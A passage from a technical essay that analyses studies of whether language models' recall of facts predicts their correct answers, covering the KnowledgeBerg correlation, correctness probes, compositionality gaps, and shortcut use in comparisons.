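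Answer formats may cause some errors of this kind. The Qwen models are the most accurate family but have low coverage scores, with Qwen3.5-27B scoring below the much smaller Gemma-3-4B. The scoring penalizes any commentary around a list, so wordy output could explain part of the difference. In the multiple-choice task, Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their program could not find an option in the required box. That may have lowered the score of Mistral-Small-24B, which had the second-highest coverage but the second-lowest accuracy. Excluding the four Qwen models raises the model-level ρ from 0.08 to 0.5, but this exclusion was chosen after seeing the results.

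Most of the coverage scores are also very low. The average over the eleven models is 19.6, which means getting two or three items right on a list of twelve. The correlation therefore largely compares lists that are all too incomplete to be much help to a model that has to count every member. The coefficients also suggest that many attempts have the same score. If no two coverage scores were equal, Kendall's coefficient would be 0.82 times Spearman's, or 0.0019. With the usual correction for ties, the published Kendall's coefficient of 0.0020 fits better if at least a fifth of the attempts share one score, most likely zero.

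Finally, the models wrote the lists in prompts separate from the questions, so a model answers without seeing its list and may recall less of it.

### The correlation that the list experiment predicts

Supplying the complete list without asking for reasoning raised average accuracy by only 2.0 points. From this result, we can roughly predict how strongly coverage should correlate with correctness under the same prompt.

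If accuracy rises in a straight line with coverage, and recalling a fact helps as much as reading it, raising Universe F1 from its average of 19.6 to 100 would add 2.0 points of accuracy, or 0.025 points per point of F1. Given that average, the better-covered half of the attempts can have a mean F1 of at most 39.3, and only if the other half has an F1 of zero. The accuracy gap between the halves would then be about one point, and the formula above gives a ρ of 0.009.

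We should have expected a coefficient of about 0.01 or less. The published 0.0023 is lower, but the difference is well within sampling error. Coverage's failure to predict the answers under this prompt needs no special explanation, since the models could not do much with the list even when they had all of it.

When the models reason step by step, the complete list adds 12.7 points. If coverage were distributed in the same way, the largest gap between the halves would be 6.2 points and ρ would be about 0.06, which is still small but six times as large as predicted without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues report no correlation for this condition.

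The relationship may not be a straight line, since a question that requires counting often needs the complete list. Suppose a list helps only if it is complete, and models recall 5% of the lists completely (an invented figure). Supplying the list then helps only in the other 95% of attempts, so a complete list must raise accuracy by 13.4 points with reasoning, slightly more than the average gain. Yet ρ would be only 0.02, because so few attempts include a completely recalled list. Under the ordinary prompt, it would be 0.004. The correlation could therefore be near zero even though complete recall makes a large difference. Comparing the attempts with complete lists to all the others would reveal that difference.

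Both versions include the effect of coverage on correct answers but leave out anything else that might link the two. A model may be more familiar with some topics than others, and familiarity could improve both its lists and its answers, which would raise the correlation above the prediction. This apparently did not happen in KnowledgeBerg, which is mildly surprising.

### Predicting correctness from a model's internal state

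A correlation near zero would also be unremarkable if nothing could predict which questions a model gets right. Several studies have tested whether probes can predict this. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. The researchers record the activations after the model has read the question but before it writes anything, and train the probe to distinguish questions the model will get right from those it will get wrong.

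They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison with KnowledgeBerg, ρ can be converted by the formula

ρ = √(12p(1 − p)) × (AUROC − 0.5)

At an accuracy of 31.9%, the published correlation (ρ) of 0.0023 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.501, and a ρ of 0.40 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.75.

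In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations separately before right answers and before wrong answers, then scored each new question by where its activations fell along the line between the two averages. They then applied the same probes to other kinds of questions. As a baseline, they trained classifiers on the text of the questions alone.

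| Questions | Probe (AUROC) | Question text only (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| The country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| School math word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text of a question usually predicted whether the model would answer correctly slightly better than probes of the model's activations did. The probes did better when the subject changed to cities or medals, which suggests that they captured something about the model's own knowledge. On math word problems, they were close to chance. When the probe scores were very low, some models answered "I don't know", even though the prompt specified a fixed answer format.

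Each of these questions asks for a single fact, so recalling the fact is nearly the same as answering correctly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. When a model recalls something related to the subject but wrong, its activations largely overlap with those that produce correct answers. A probe of these states could therefore miss errors of counting or comparison, which are common in KnowledgeBerg.

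Success at reasoning is also predictable, but the probe has to be trained on reasoning questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.85 for probes trained on math problems, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a classifier that used only the words of the problem. The more a model reasoned, the harder its success was to predict. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort, the AUROC fell from 0.78 at the lowest level to 0.64 at the highest, while accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the highest level, so part of the signal was probably still there but harder for a simple probe to detect.

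The early part of the reasoning can also help predict whether the answer will be correct. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe after the model had written 48 tokens, using only attempts in which the model had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. A language model trained to judge the visible text predicted about as well as the probe, so the text also contained a predictive signal. These estimates are imprecise because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong.

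Much of the signal that probes detect is question difficulty. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one model's correctness from a different model's activations. These usually did as well as probes trained on the first model's own activations. Pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the math questions, so a sign that one model would fail was usually a sign that the other would too.

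Ashuach and colleagues then tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For factual questions, probes trained on a model's own activations now predicted its correctness better, closing about 5% of the gap between the best probe trained on another model's activations and a perfect probe. For math questions, they had no advantage. A model's activations therefore contain a little information about its own memory that another model's do not, but most of the predictability comes from the questions.

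These results come from other question sets, so they don't show that a probe would work on KnowledgeBerg, but they make it unlikely that correctness is inherently unpredictable. A probe can use any clue, including the topic and the type of problem, while Universe F1 measures only one of the things a correct answer requires. If a probe predicted KnowledgeBerg answers well where Universe F1 does not, answering correctly would probably depend on the operations or on knowledge that Universe F1 misses.

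### A more decisive analysis

KnowledgeBerg's questions and lists are public, so other researchers could repeat the comparison and keep the score of every attempt. They should ask for step-by-step reasoning and allow enough tokens for it, because the facts made a large difference under that condition. They should also compute a separate correlation for each model.

Ogunade's procedure for languages would work for models with little change. It uses a partial Spearman correlation, which removes the influence of other variables before comparing the ranks. For models, those variables would be list size and the number of operations. The researchers would then combine the eleven coefficients into one estimate and also report each one, in case some are positive and others negative. A simpler alternative is the method that *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes for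 psychological experiments with several measurements per person. This method estimates the association that the individuals share and excludes differences between their averages. Applied to models, it would keep a family with low coverage and high accuracy from distorting the result.

The confidence intervals should treat each list as a cluster, for example by repeatedly drawing whole lists at random and recalculating the coefficient. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes another option, a statistical model that gives each group of questions its own level of difficulty. This statistical model assumes that questions are equally similar within every group, but some lists may have four nearly identical questions and others four very different ones.

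Under the straight-line assumption, the expected coefficient is about 0.06. For a single model with 4,800 questions on 1,183 lists, the standard error would be between 0.014 and 0.029, so one model might not be enough to detect a coefficient that small, but eleven together could be. The researchers should also report accuracy separately for complete lists, in case only complete recall helps, and check whether each list gives the right counts for its question. If the correlation stayed near zero with all these changes, and accuracy was no higher for complete lists, there would be much better evidence that recalling the facts does not predict a correct answer on these questions.

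## Questions a model misses although it knows every required fact

The KnowledgeBerg correlation mostly compares attempts in which a model recalled little of a list with attempts in which it recalled slightly more, so it reveals little about what happens when a model knows every fact it needs. Other researchers study that case directly by checking each required fact separately, keeping only the questions whose facts the model gets right, and counting how many of those questions it still gets wrong.

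### Selecting questions by what the model knows

Consider the question of when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born. The required facts are that John Boyne wrote the book and that he was born in 1971. A researcher asks the model who wrote the book, when Boyne was born and, in a third prompt, the whole question. If either of the first two answers is wrong, the researcher drops the question. A wrong final answer to one of the remaining questions is a composition failure, and the failure rate is

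failure rate = wrong final answers with all facts known / all questions with all facts known

If a model knows both facts for 60 of 100 two-fact questions and answers 36 of those 60 correctly, its failure rate is 24/60, or 40%.

A high rate of such misses is good evidence that knowing the facts one at a time is not enough, because the researcher kept only questions whose facts the model knows. The remaining explanation is mostly what KnowledgeBerg calls application. But the rate alone can't show whether knowing the facts predicts a correct answer, since that also depends on how the model does on the questions the researcher dropped. The table shows two invented models that each know the facts for half of the questions.

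| Model | Wrong with all facts known | Wrong with facts missing | Correlation between knowing the facts and answering correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 90% | 0.52 |
| B | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Both models have a failure rate of 40%. Knowing the facts strongly predicts a correct answer for model A but does not predict one for model B.

Keeping only the questions whose facts a model knows also changes the mix of questions. Models know more about famous subjects, so more of the remaining questions are about those, and the set differs from model to model. Questions that need many facts are less likely to remain. If a model knows each fact with a probability of 88%, and the facts are independent, it knows both facts for 77% of two-fact questions but all eight for only 36% of eight-fact questions.

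### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues gave this failure rate its usual name, the compositionality gap, in 2022. They tested the GPT-3 family on two-step recall questions about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge, and found that the models often missed the whole question even when they answered both parts correctly.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test with newer models. They showed each model ten solved examples, such as book titles paired with their authors' birth years, and then a new one to solve. Their widest comparison used four tasks with 100 questions each.

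| Models compared | Main difference | Failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | Size | 72% and 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | Size | 74% and 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | Written reasoning | 41% and 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | Written reasoning | 49% and 18% |

Larger models failed less often, but the improvement shrank with size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 did as well as the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter version. The lowest failure rate in the table is 18%, for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. However, o4-mini also differs from GPT-4o in ways OpenAI has not disclosed, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop from GPT-4o's 49%.

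Only two of the four tasks require facts about the world: giving the birth year of a book's author, and naming the capital of the country where a national park lies. The other two are giving the opposite of a word in Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The prompts also gave examples without stating the task, so a model could know every fact and still fail to work out the task. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added a short instruction, such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the failure rate fell more steeply as model size increased, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing the gap, so some of the original failures were probably misunderstandings of the task.

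They also gave smaller models a longer list of 18 tasks. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed between 20% and 100% of the questions whose parts it could solve, depending on the task. Across tasks, how often it knew all the parts was uncorrelated with how often it solved the whole question (r² = 0.00, the square of the ordinary correlation). This looks like the KnowledgeBerg result at the level of tasks, but the tasks range from translation to spelling words backwards, and such differences in difficulty can easily hide a relation.

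Models sometimes answer wrongly even after retrieving the intermediate fact, such as the author's name. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested for this by translating a model's activations at each layer into the words they most resembled. In several tasks, the intermediate fact was clearly present even in attempts that ended in a wrong answer.

### Two checks on every fact

Yu and colleagues tested models on 390 questions that draw on 79 dated facts, such as the invention of the telephone in 1876 and the first powered flight in 1903. Because a single correct reply can be luck, they counted an error as a composition failure only if the model passed two checks. It first had to give each required fact correctly in all four wordings of a question about it. It then had to answer each part of the main question correctly when asked it separately.

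Using only the second check would have raised the failure rates by 2.5 to 9.8 points. Some apparent composition failures are therefore cases where the model knows a fact only some of the time.

The simplest questions ask which of two events, always more than 50 years apart, came first. The rest require more dates and ask the model to sort several events, identify which events came after a given one, or identify which event fell between two others.

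Three of the models knew nearly the same share of the facts but differed widely on the two-fact questions. The table gives exact 95% intervals for the failure rate.

| Model | Final stage of training | Stable facts | Failures on two-fact questions | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 87.7% | 0 of 17 (0%) | 0–20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Human feedback | 89.9% | 3 of 25 (12%) | 3–31% |
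| DeepHermes-3-8B | Imitation of written reasoning | 88.0% | 9 of 19 (47%) | 24–71% |

The samples are small because the benchmark has only 30 two-fact questions and some failed the checks. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference between Qwen3 and DeepHermes, but it could easily explain the difference between Qwen3 and Qwen2.5.

Yu and colleagues also built several companion sets. One has 360 short questions about facts that Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and a Mistral model all knew. Qwen3 again failed none of them, Qwen2.5 failed 10.8% and DeepHermes failed 16.4%. On a harder set of short questions, Qwen3 failed 3.4%, DeepHermes 40.2% and Qwen2.5 50.4%. Qwen3's lead is therefore fairly reliable, but the order of the other two depends on the questions. The 47% is probably too high as a general estimate for DeepHermes.

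When whole models are compared, these results agree with KnowledgeBerg, where average coverage and average accuracy were almost unrelated. A model that knows 88% of the dates may fail almost none of the simple comparisons or a large share of them.

### Failure and the number of facts

Failure rates rose sharply with the number of facts. Qwen2.5 failed 12.0% of questions with two facts, 69.8% with four, 78.9% with six and 81.1% with eight. All four models that passed the checks often enough, including Mistral-7B-Instruct, failed at least two-thirds of the questions in the six-fact group.

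Some increase in the failure rate is inevitable, because each additional fact is another chance to make a mistake. If a model mishandled each fact independently, a failure rate of 12% with two facts would imply about 23% with four and 40% with eight. The actual increase from two to four is far larger. But the two-fact questions are deliberately easy. Their dates are more than 50 years apart, so a model only needs to know them roughly.

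The grouping by number of facts is also rough. Yu and colleagues put questions with seven, nine and eleven facts in the four-, six- and eight-fact groups. For some questions, they count only the candidate events and leave out the dates of the events that begin or end a period. Few of the longer questions pass the checks. Qwen3 had only 11 passing questions in the eight-fact group, and the paper gives its failure rate there as 100% in one place and 92.3% in another.

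The task matters at least as much as the number of facts. In the four-fact group, Qwen3 failed 38.5% of the questions about which events came after a given one, 41.2% of those about a period and 92.9% of the sorting questions. Four events can be sorted in 24 ways, and only one is right. A model that knows all four dates still fails if it misplaces one event, even if the other three are in the right order.

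### Better answers from the same facts

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning to test whether training could reduce these failures without adding facts. The model wrote eight answers to each training question, and the training made answers like the correct ones more likely. A small part of the reward was for following the answer format. The table gives the failure rates before training and after each of four versions of the training.

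| Training | Two facts | Four facts | Six facts | Eight facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Two and four facts | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5% | 74.2% |
| Two, four and six facts | 4.0% | 24.1% | 52.4% | 76.9% |
| Two, four and six facts, longer training | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| Two, four, six and eight facts, longer training | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

The share of stable facts changed by at most about three points, but the failure rate on four-fact questions fell by 45 to 62 points. The training therefore changed how well the model used its facts far more than which facts it had. Pooling attempts from before and after training would weaken the correlation between coverage and accuracy, because accuracy would differ greatly at nearly the same coverage.

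The gains may come partly from memorized answers. The training sets had 120, 210 and 300 questions, matching the numbers of test questions with two, four, six and eight facts. Yu and colleagues do not rule out that the training and test questions were the same. Questions with a number of facts not used in training give a cleaner test. After training on questions with two and four facts, the failure rate fell by 19 points on questions with six facts but only 7 on questions with eight.

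Other kinds of training on the same material were less effective. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5 to reproduce the correct answers, it still failed 63.8% of the four-fact questions. When they trained it to reproduce written reasoning along with the answers, it failed 76.9%, more than before training.

Longer reasoning also helped. The earlier prompts asked for only one to four sentences of reasoning. Yu and colleagues then switched on Qwen3's thinking mode, which let it write up to about 16,000 tokens before answering. This corrected 13 of 18 failures on questions with four facts, 7 of 10 with six and 3 of 4 with eight, or 70 to 75% in each group. The remaining failure rates were 19 to 29% and no longer rose steadily with the number of facts. Sorting improved the most, to a failure rate of 4.0%, but the model still missed 53.1% of the questions about which events came after a given event.

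With thinking, the share of stable facts fell from 87.7% to 82.3%, so better memory for dates does not explain the improvement. When the prompt asked Qwen2.5 for step-by-step reasoning, its share of stable facts also fell, to 79.7%, and its overall failure rate fell to 43.2%. Most of the failures in the main test therefore depended on how much the models wrote before answering, not on fixed limits on what they could do with their facts.

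Small changes in the prompt also affected the results. On 122 questions whose facts Qwen2.5 knew, its accuracy was 26.2% with the usual brief reasoning and 19.7% when the prompt asked only for an answer. Without reasoning, the model declined to answer 25.4% of the questions, compared with 3.3% with reasoning.

### Supplied facts and scoring errors

Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 on 165 questions about made-up family relations, positions and quantities, with the facts given in the prompt. The model answered every part correctly for 36 questions, but they report that it got the whole question wrong in 32 of those (88.9%). They conclude that the model has trouble combining facts, not recalling them.

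But the published counts contradict each other. In one group of 33 questions about positions, the model answered 97% of the whole questions correctly, which allows only one wrong answer. Yet the same table lists 11 wrong answers among the 12 questions in that group whose parts the model got right. The failures in the five groups also add up to 28, not the published total of 32. This test is therefore not usable evidence that the failures persist when a model is given the facts.

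Scoring errors inflate the failure rates in the closed-book tests as well. The researchers reviewed 251 failures and attributed 70, or 28%, to scoring or the format of the answer. The most common real error was confusing the order of events or the limits of a period, which happened in 88 cases. All 251 failures came from the companion sets, so the share due to scoring or format may differ for the main 390 questions.

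The true share of scoring errors may be higher than 28%, because two of the examples that Yu and colleagues present as genuine failures have flawed answer keys. One question asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. The model named Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, which is correct, but the answer key lists the Cuban Missile Crisis. Another question asks for an event between the end of the First World War and the invention of the light bulb, and its key lists the French Revolution, which came before both.

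The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. In a sample of 225 answers, it accepted 56% of those that a human annotator considered correct, and 24% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the grader probably did better overall. Still, Qwen2.5's high failure rates on the longer questions are best read as upper limits.

### Problems solved in parts but not as a whole

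The same design works for mathematics, where the parts are intermediate results instead of remembered facts. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 354 problems. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had divided each problem into steps with known answers, called milestones. For a problem about a 60 km journey by train and bicycle, one milestone might be an equation for the total travel time, and the next might be a factored form of that equation.

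Each model had eight attempts at every milestone and passed a milestone if it solved it at least once. It also had 24 attempts at the whole problem: eight with the problem alone, eight with a list of the milestones, and eight with the list and all the milestone answers. Wang and colleagues counted a composition gap when a model passed every milestone but failed all 24 attempts at the whole problem. This is stricter than the compositionality gap, because the model must fail even when the prompt includes the milestone answers.

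By this measure, each model missed 33 to 48% of the problems despite knowing every required fact. The grading program compared formulas by fixed rules, so it rejected some correct answers written in unusual forms. Another language model then reviewed the failures, and the researchers removed those it attributed to grading or format, which lowered the range to 24 to 37%.

Even these lower shares include many errors that are not failures to combine known results. Two of the researchers read 100 problems that one of the models had never solved. They judged that the list of milestones lacked a necessary step in 50 cases, that the reference answer was defective in 26, and that the model had failed to combine known results in only 18. When the same model tried those 18 again, it solved 11 at least once, with or without help.

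That model was no longer available for a further check, so Wang and colleagues gave the 18 problems to Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. With all the milestone answers in the prompt, it solved 16 at least once. One of the other two problems had wrong milestone answers, and the other is a clear case of composition failure. Qwen3-8B solved both of its milestones in 8 of 8 attempts. Even with both answers in the prompt, it got the area the problem asks for wrong in all 8 attempts, answering 5 or 65/4 instead of 19/4. gpt-oss-20b solved the problem from the same prompt in 6 of 8 attempts, so the prompt contained enough information.

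Unlike most such studies, this one also reports what happened when a model did not pass every milestone. The figures below combine all six models and count a problem as solved if at least one of the eight unaided attempts was correct.

| Milestones | Cases | Whole problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| All passed | 1,754 | 533 (30.4%) |
| At least one failed | 370 | 101 (27.3%) |

The difference is only three points, a correlation of 0.03, so passing all the milestones barely predicted which problems a model would solve.

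But the choice of problems weakens this result. Wang and colleagues kept only problems for which an early Qwen model solved every milestone but failed the whole problem eight times. This excluded problems where that model solved both the milestones and the whole problem, and problems where it failed a milestone. Those are the cases that would make milestones predict success, so the correlation could be much stronger on an unselected set of problems.

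### Facts that a model never saw combined

Nobody outside the company that trained an ordinary model can check whether its training text already contained the facts in combination. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled the training text by inventing 100,000 people and training small models on their biographies. Each person had six attributes, including a birthday and a city of birth, plus one friend and one enemy.

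All the people appeared in biographies that stated their facts one at a time. For half of them, the training text also included statements that combined two facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". Each person's friends and enemies came from the same half as that person, so nobody in the other half appeared in a combined statement. The researchers then asked two-step questions, such as where someone's friend was born, and the models had to answer without writing any reasoning.

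Without combined statements, a model correctly answered 97% of the single-fact questions about the second half but only about 1% of the two-step questions. It named the right friend about 86% of the time and the right city of birth 92% of the time, so even with its slightly weaker recall of friends, it would have answered nearly 80% of the two-step questions if it had combined the two facts reliably. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters all scored about 1% on the two-step questions.

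Combined statements raised accuracy on two-step questions to as much as 76% for the people they described. Accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% for people without combined statements, in all nine mixtures of training text. When Karmim and colleagues counted only the questions for which a model gave both facts correctly, the model answered up to 60% of them correctly for people with combined statements and none for people without.

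The models probably did not learn to combine facts, even in the successful cases. The statement about Marcus Halloway's friend already contains the answer to the two-step question, so a model can store it as one more fact about Marcus. Two results support this explanation. Statements that also named the friend did not help on their own, perhaps because the model could learn them as facts about the friend. Accuracy on three-step questions, which no training statement answered, stayed at 1 or 2% throughout. Karmim and colleagues likewise conclude that the models learned associations for particular people, not a general way of combining facts.

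With the best mixture, the model answered 60% of two-step questions correctly when it knew both facts, compared with 76% of all two-step questions. If both figures come from the same set of questions, the model did better when it failed to give one or both facts.

The experiment shows how completely models can fail to answer a question even when they know the separate facts. But the 1% figure is evidence only about models that answer without reasoning first and are much smaller than those in general use. In Qwen3, written reasoning corrected most such failures.

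### Starting from the wrong answers

All these studies measure how often a model fails when it knows the facts. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead start with the questions a model failed and measure how many of the facts it knew. They divided the facts in a document collection into small connected groups, called knowledge units. For each unit, they tested whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct could recognize the facts in multiple-choice questions and recall them in fill-in-the-blank questions. Other questions tested whether it could understand the facts, reason with them or apply them to a case.

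| Type of failed question | Recalled every measured fact | Failed both recognition and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Reasoning | 5.3% | 36.6% |
| Application | 13.3% | 29.1% |

Of the units with a failed application question, 13.3% are candidates for composition failure, because the model recalled every measured fact. In 29.1%, the model could neither recognize nor recall the facts, so missing knowledge is a likely cause. In the remaining 57.6%, the model showed partial knowledge. For example, it may have recognized the facts without recalling them, or recalled only some of them. Jiang and colleagues caution that a question may require facts they did not measure, so even the 13.3% may include some cases of missing knowledge.

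This percentage is not comparable with the failure rates above because it has a different denominator, and it can be low simply because the model rarely knows all the required facts. Suppose a model knows all the facts for 20 of 100 questions and gets 10 of those wrong, along with 65 of the other 80. It fails on 50% of the questions whose facts it knows, but those failures make up only 10 of its 75 wrong answers, or 13.3%.

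We also can't tell from the 13.3% whether recall predicts success, because Jiang and colleagues do not report how often the model recalled every fact for the questions it got right. If that figure were also 13.3%, recall would predict nothing, whereas at 60% it would be a strong predictor.

The researchers repeated the test after one round of further training. Among units where the model failed the application questions both before and after this training, the share with full recall rose from 12.2% to 40.9%. The model had learned many of the facts but still could not apply them. This comparison leaves out every unit where the new facts led to a correct answer. There were probably many, since the model's overall score on the researchers' own test of company safety and compliance rules rose from 17.4 to 31.5 after the first round.

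## Answers reached without using the required facts

A model can also answer correctly without knowing the required facts, or without using them if it does. For example, a person could settle whether the Nile or the Danube is longer by comparing their lengths. A model that knows neither length has zero coverage but may still answer correctly. It may guess right, since there are only two options. It may have memorized the answer from a text that compares the rivers. Or it may deduce the answer from knowing that the Nile is one of the world's two longest rivers and the Danube is not.

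### Comparing two entities

Lehmann and colleagues tested ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on questions of this kind. They chose ten types of entity, each with one numerical attribute, such as the length of rivers, the population of cities or the hotness of chili peppers. The true values came from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They paired the entities at random. Few such pairs appear together on the web, so the models had probably memorized few of the answers.

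Each model compared each pair in 12 prompts. Six wordings, three of which asked for the larger entity and three for the smaller, presented the names in both orders. Other prompts asked for the value of each entity in three wordings, and the researchers kept the number the model was most confident of. They calculated three measures:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons that the model gets right.
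- Numerical accuracy is the share of comparisons that would be right if the model followed its own two numbers.
- Internal consistency is the share of comparisons that agree with those numbers, whether or not the numbers are right.

Suppose a model gives 2,000 km for the Danube and 5,000 km for the Nile but answers that the Danube is longer. Both numbers are too low, but their order is right, so the pair counts toward numerical accuracy. The comparison is wrong and inconsistent with the model's own numbers.

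Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy, so the models would have done better by comparing their own numbers. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, from barely above chance in the smallest models, but numerical accuracy did not always rise. Mistral-7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 had higher numerical accuracy than some much larger models but lower pairwise accuracy.

The scoring somewhat favored the numerical answers. If a reply contained several numbers, the program used the one closest to the true value. Pairwise accuracy was an average over all 12 prompts, and most models did worse when asked for the smaller entity. The true gap is therefore probably narrower than the measured one.

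### Shortcuts in place of numbers

Lehmann and colleagues tested three shortcuts that could explain the answers. A model may favor the name in a certain position, the more popular entity (measured by page views), or the name more closely associated with words such as "longest" and "largest".

A model with no population figures could do better than guessing by picking the more famous country, which had the larger population in 68% of the pairs. For chemical elements, picking the more famous one would give the higher atomic number only 24% of the time, because familiar elements such as hydrogen and carbon have low atomic numbers.

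Fame and size often go together, so the researchers built a balanced set of comparisons. Each shortcut pointed to the right answer half the time, as did the model's own numbers, and every combination was equally common. The researchers then divided a model's accuracy when a cue was right by its accuracy when the cue was wrong. A ratio of 1 means the cue made no difference.

Position had the strongest effect of the three shortcuts in every model. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct name was in its preferred position, a ratio of almost 2. The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and 1.05 to 1.15 for word association. The ratio between accuracy when the model's own numbers were right and accuracy when they were wrong rose to around 1.5 in the largest models. If such a model gets half of the balanced set right, a ratio of 1.5 means 60%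 accuracy with the right numbers and 40% with the wrong ones. That is a correlation of 0.2, so the model's knowledge predicted its answers only modestly.

A simple statistical model that used only the three shortcuts predicted 59 to 70% of the language models' choices. Its predictions were better than ones based on the language models' own numbers for the smallest models, but usually worse for larger ones.

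Larger models also relied on their numerical estimates more selectively. They tended to follow them when the two values were far apart, and when the estimates were accurate and varied little with the wording. The smallest models showed almost no such pattern. This may be why larger models make better comparisons even when their estimates are no more accurate, but the analysis did not test what caused the models' choices.

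When the numbers and the shortcuts favored the same answer, Lehmann and colleagues repeated the question with the names swapped. In about 30% of these cases, the model kept its answer even though the shortcuts now favored the other one, so it was probably using its numbers. In roughly half of the cases for the larger models, the numbers and shortcuts still agreed after the swap, so the test could not show which the model had used.

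Chain of thought raised the pairwise accuracy of three Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 points and their internal consistency by nearly as much. With it, the shortcuts had almost no effect on the two larger models. Consistency was still well below 100%. Some models chose an answer first and then produced numbers to justify it, and others recalled different numbers from those they had given before.

In one example, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 compared Mount Davis in the United States, which is 979 meters high, with Grand Colombier in France, which is 1,534. When asked for the heights directly, it gave 2,160 and 1,686 meters, which would have predicted a wrong answer about which is lower. But when asked which mountain is lower, it recalled 1,482 and 1,547 meters and correctly chose Mount Davis. Its new figure for Mount Davis was still about 500 meters too high, but it was below the figure for Grand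 Colombier.

### Formulas displaced by examples

The prompt can also steer a model away from knowledge it would otherwise use. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* with 60 tasks from five sciences. In each task, the model had to infer a hidden quantity from data and put it into a textbook formula. For example, it might use a few temperature readings to work out how fast an object is cooling, then apply Newton's law of cooling to predict when it will reach a given temperature.

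GPT-5.2 attempted 50 versions of each task without examples and 50 with ten solved examples, for a total of 6,000 trials. The examples gave the inputs and the correct result but not the derivation. They came from the same formula as the test problem, so they did not contradict what the model knew. GPT-4o then classified the written reasoning by whether the model had used the formula, fitted a pattern to the examples or data, or mixed the two. Its classifications agreed with those of human readers on 96% of a sample of 100.

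| Field | Accuracy without examples (%) | Accuracy with ten (%) | Formula used without examples (%) | Formula used with ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3 | 72.7 | 100.0 | 80.3 |
| Chemistry | 66.0 | 59.8 | 91.8 | 81.3 |
| Physics | 85.0 | 85.2 | 99.8 | 93.8 |
| Biology | 71.2 | 72.5 | 87.8 | 74.7 |
| Geoscience | 55.3 | 68.7 | 85.7 | 65.7 |

With examples, the model used the formula less often in every field, but its accuracy clearly fell only in economics and chemistry. In one economics task, it derived the correct value of 1,481.5 without examples. When given examples, it started the same derivation but then estimated the result from two nearby examples and got 1,544.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 also did worse in economics and better in geoscience with examples.

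The published counts for the trials with examples imply that 77% of the answers based on the formula alone were correct, compared with 52% of the others, a correlation of about 0.22 between using only the formula and being correct. But the other answers still made up 15% of all correct answers. In geoscience they made up 32%, about half from pattern fitting alone and half from a mixture.

Most of the improvement in geoscience came from answers that used the formula alone, whose accuracy rose from 54.1% to 71.6%. Jang and colleagues argue that the improvement hides a loss because the model replaced derivation with pattern fitting, but their counts suggest that this replacement explains only a small part of the improvement. The examples may have helped the model apply the formula. In a task about sediment sinking through water, for instance, the model without examples subtracted a change in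 depth that it should have added, and the examples made the right direction clear.

In another test, the researchers replaced the scientific terms with invented ones, and accuracy without examples fell to between 2.5% and 13.8%. They conclude that the model finds the formula by recognizing the field's vocabulary. That is plausible, but without the terms, a problem may not contain enough information for anyone to identify the right law.

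### Better answers to harder questions

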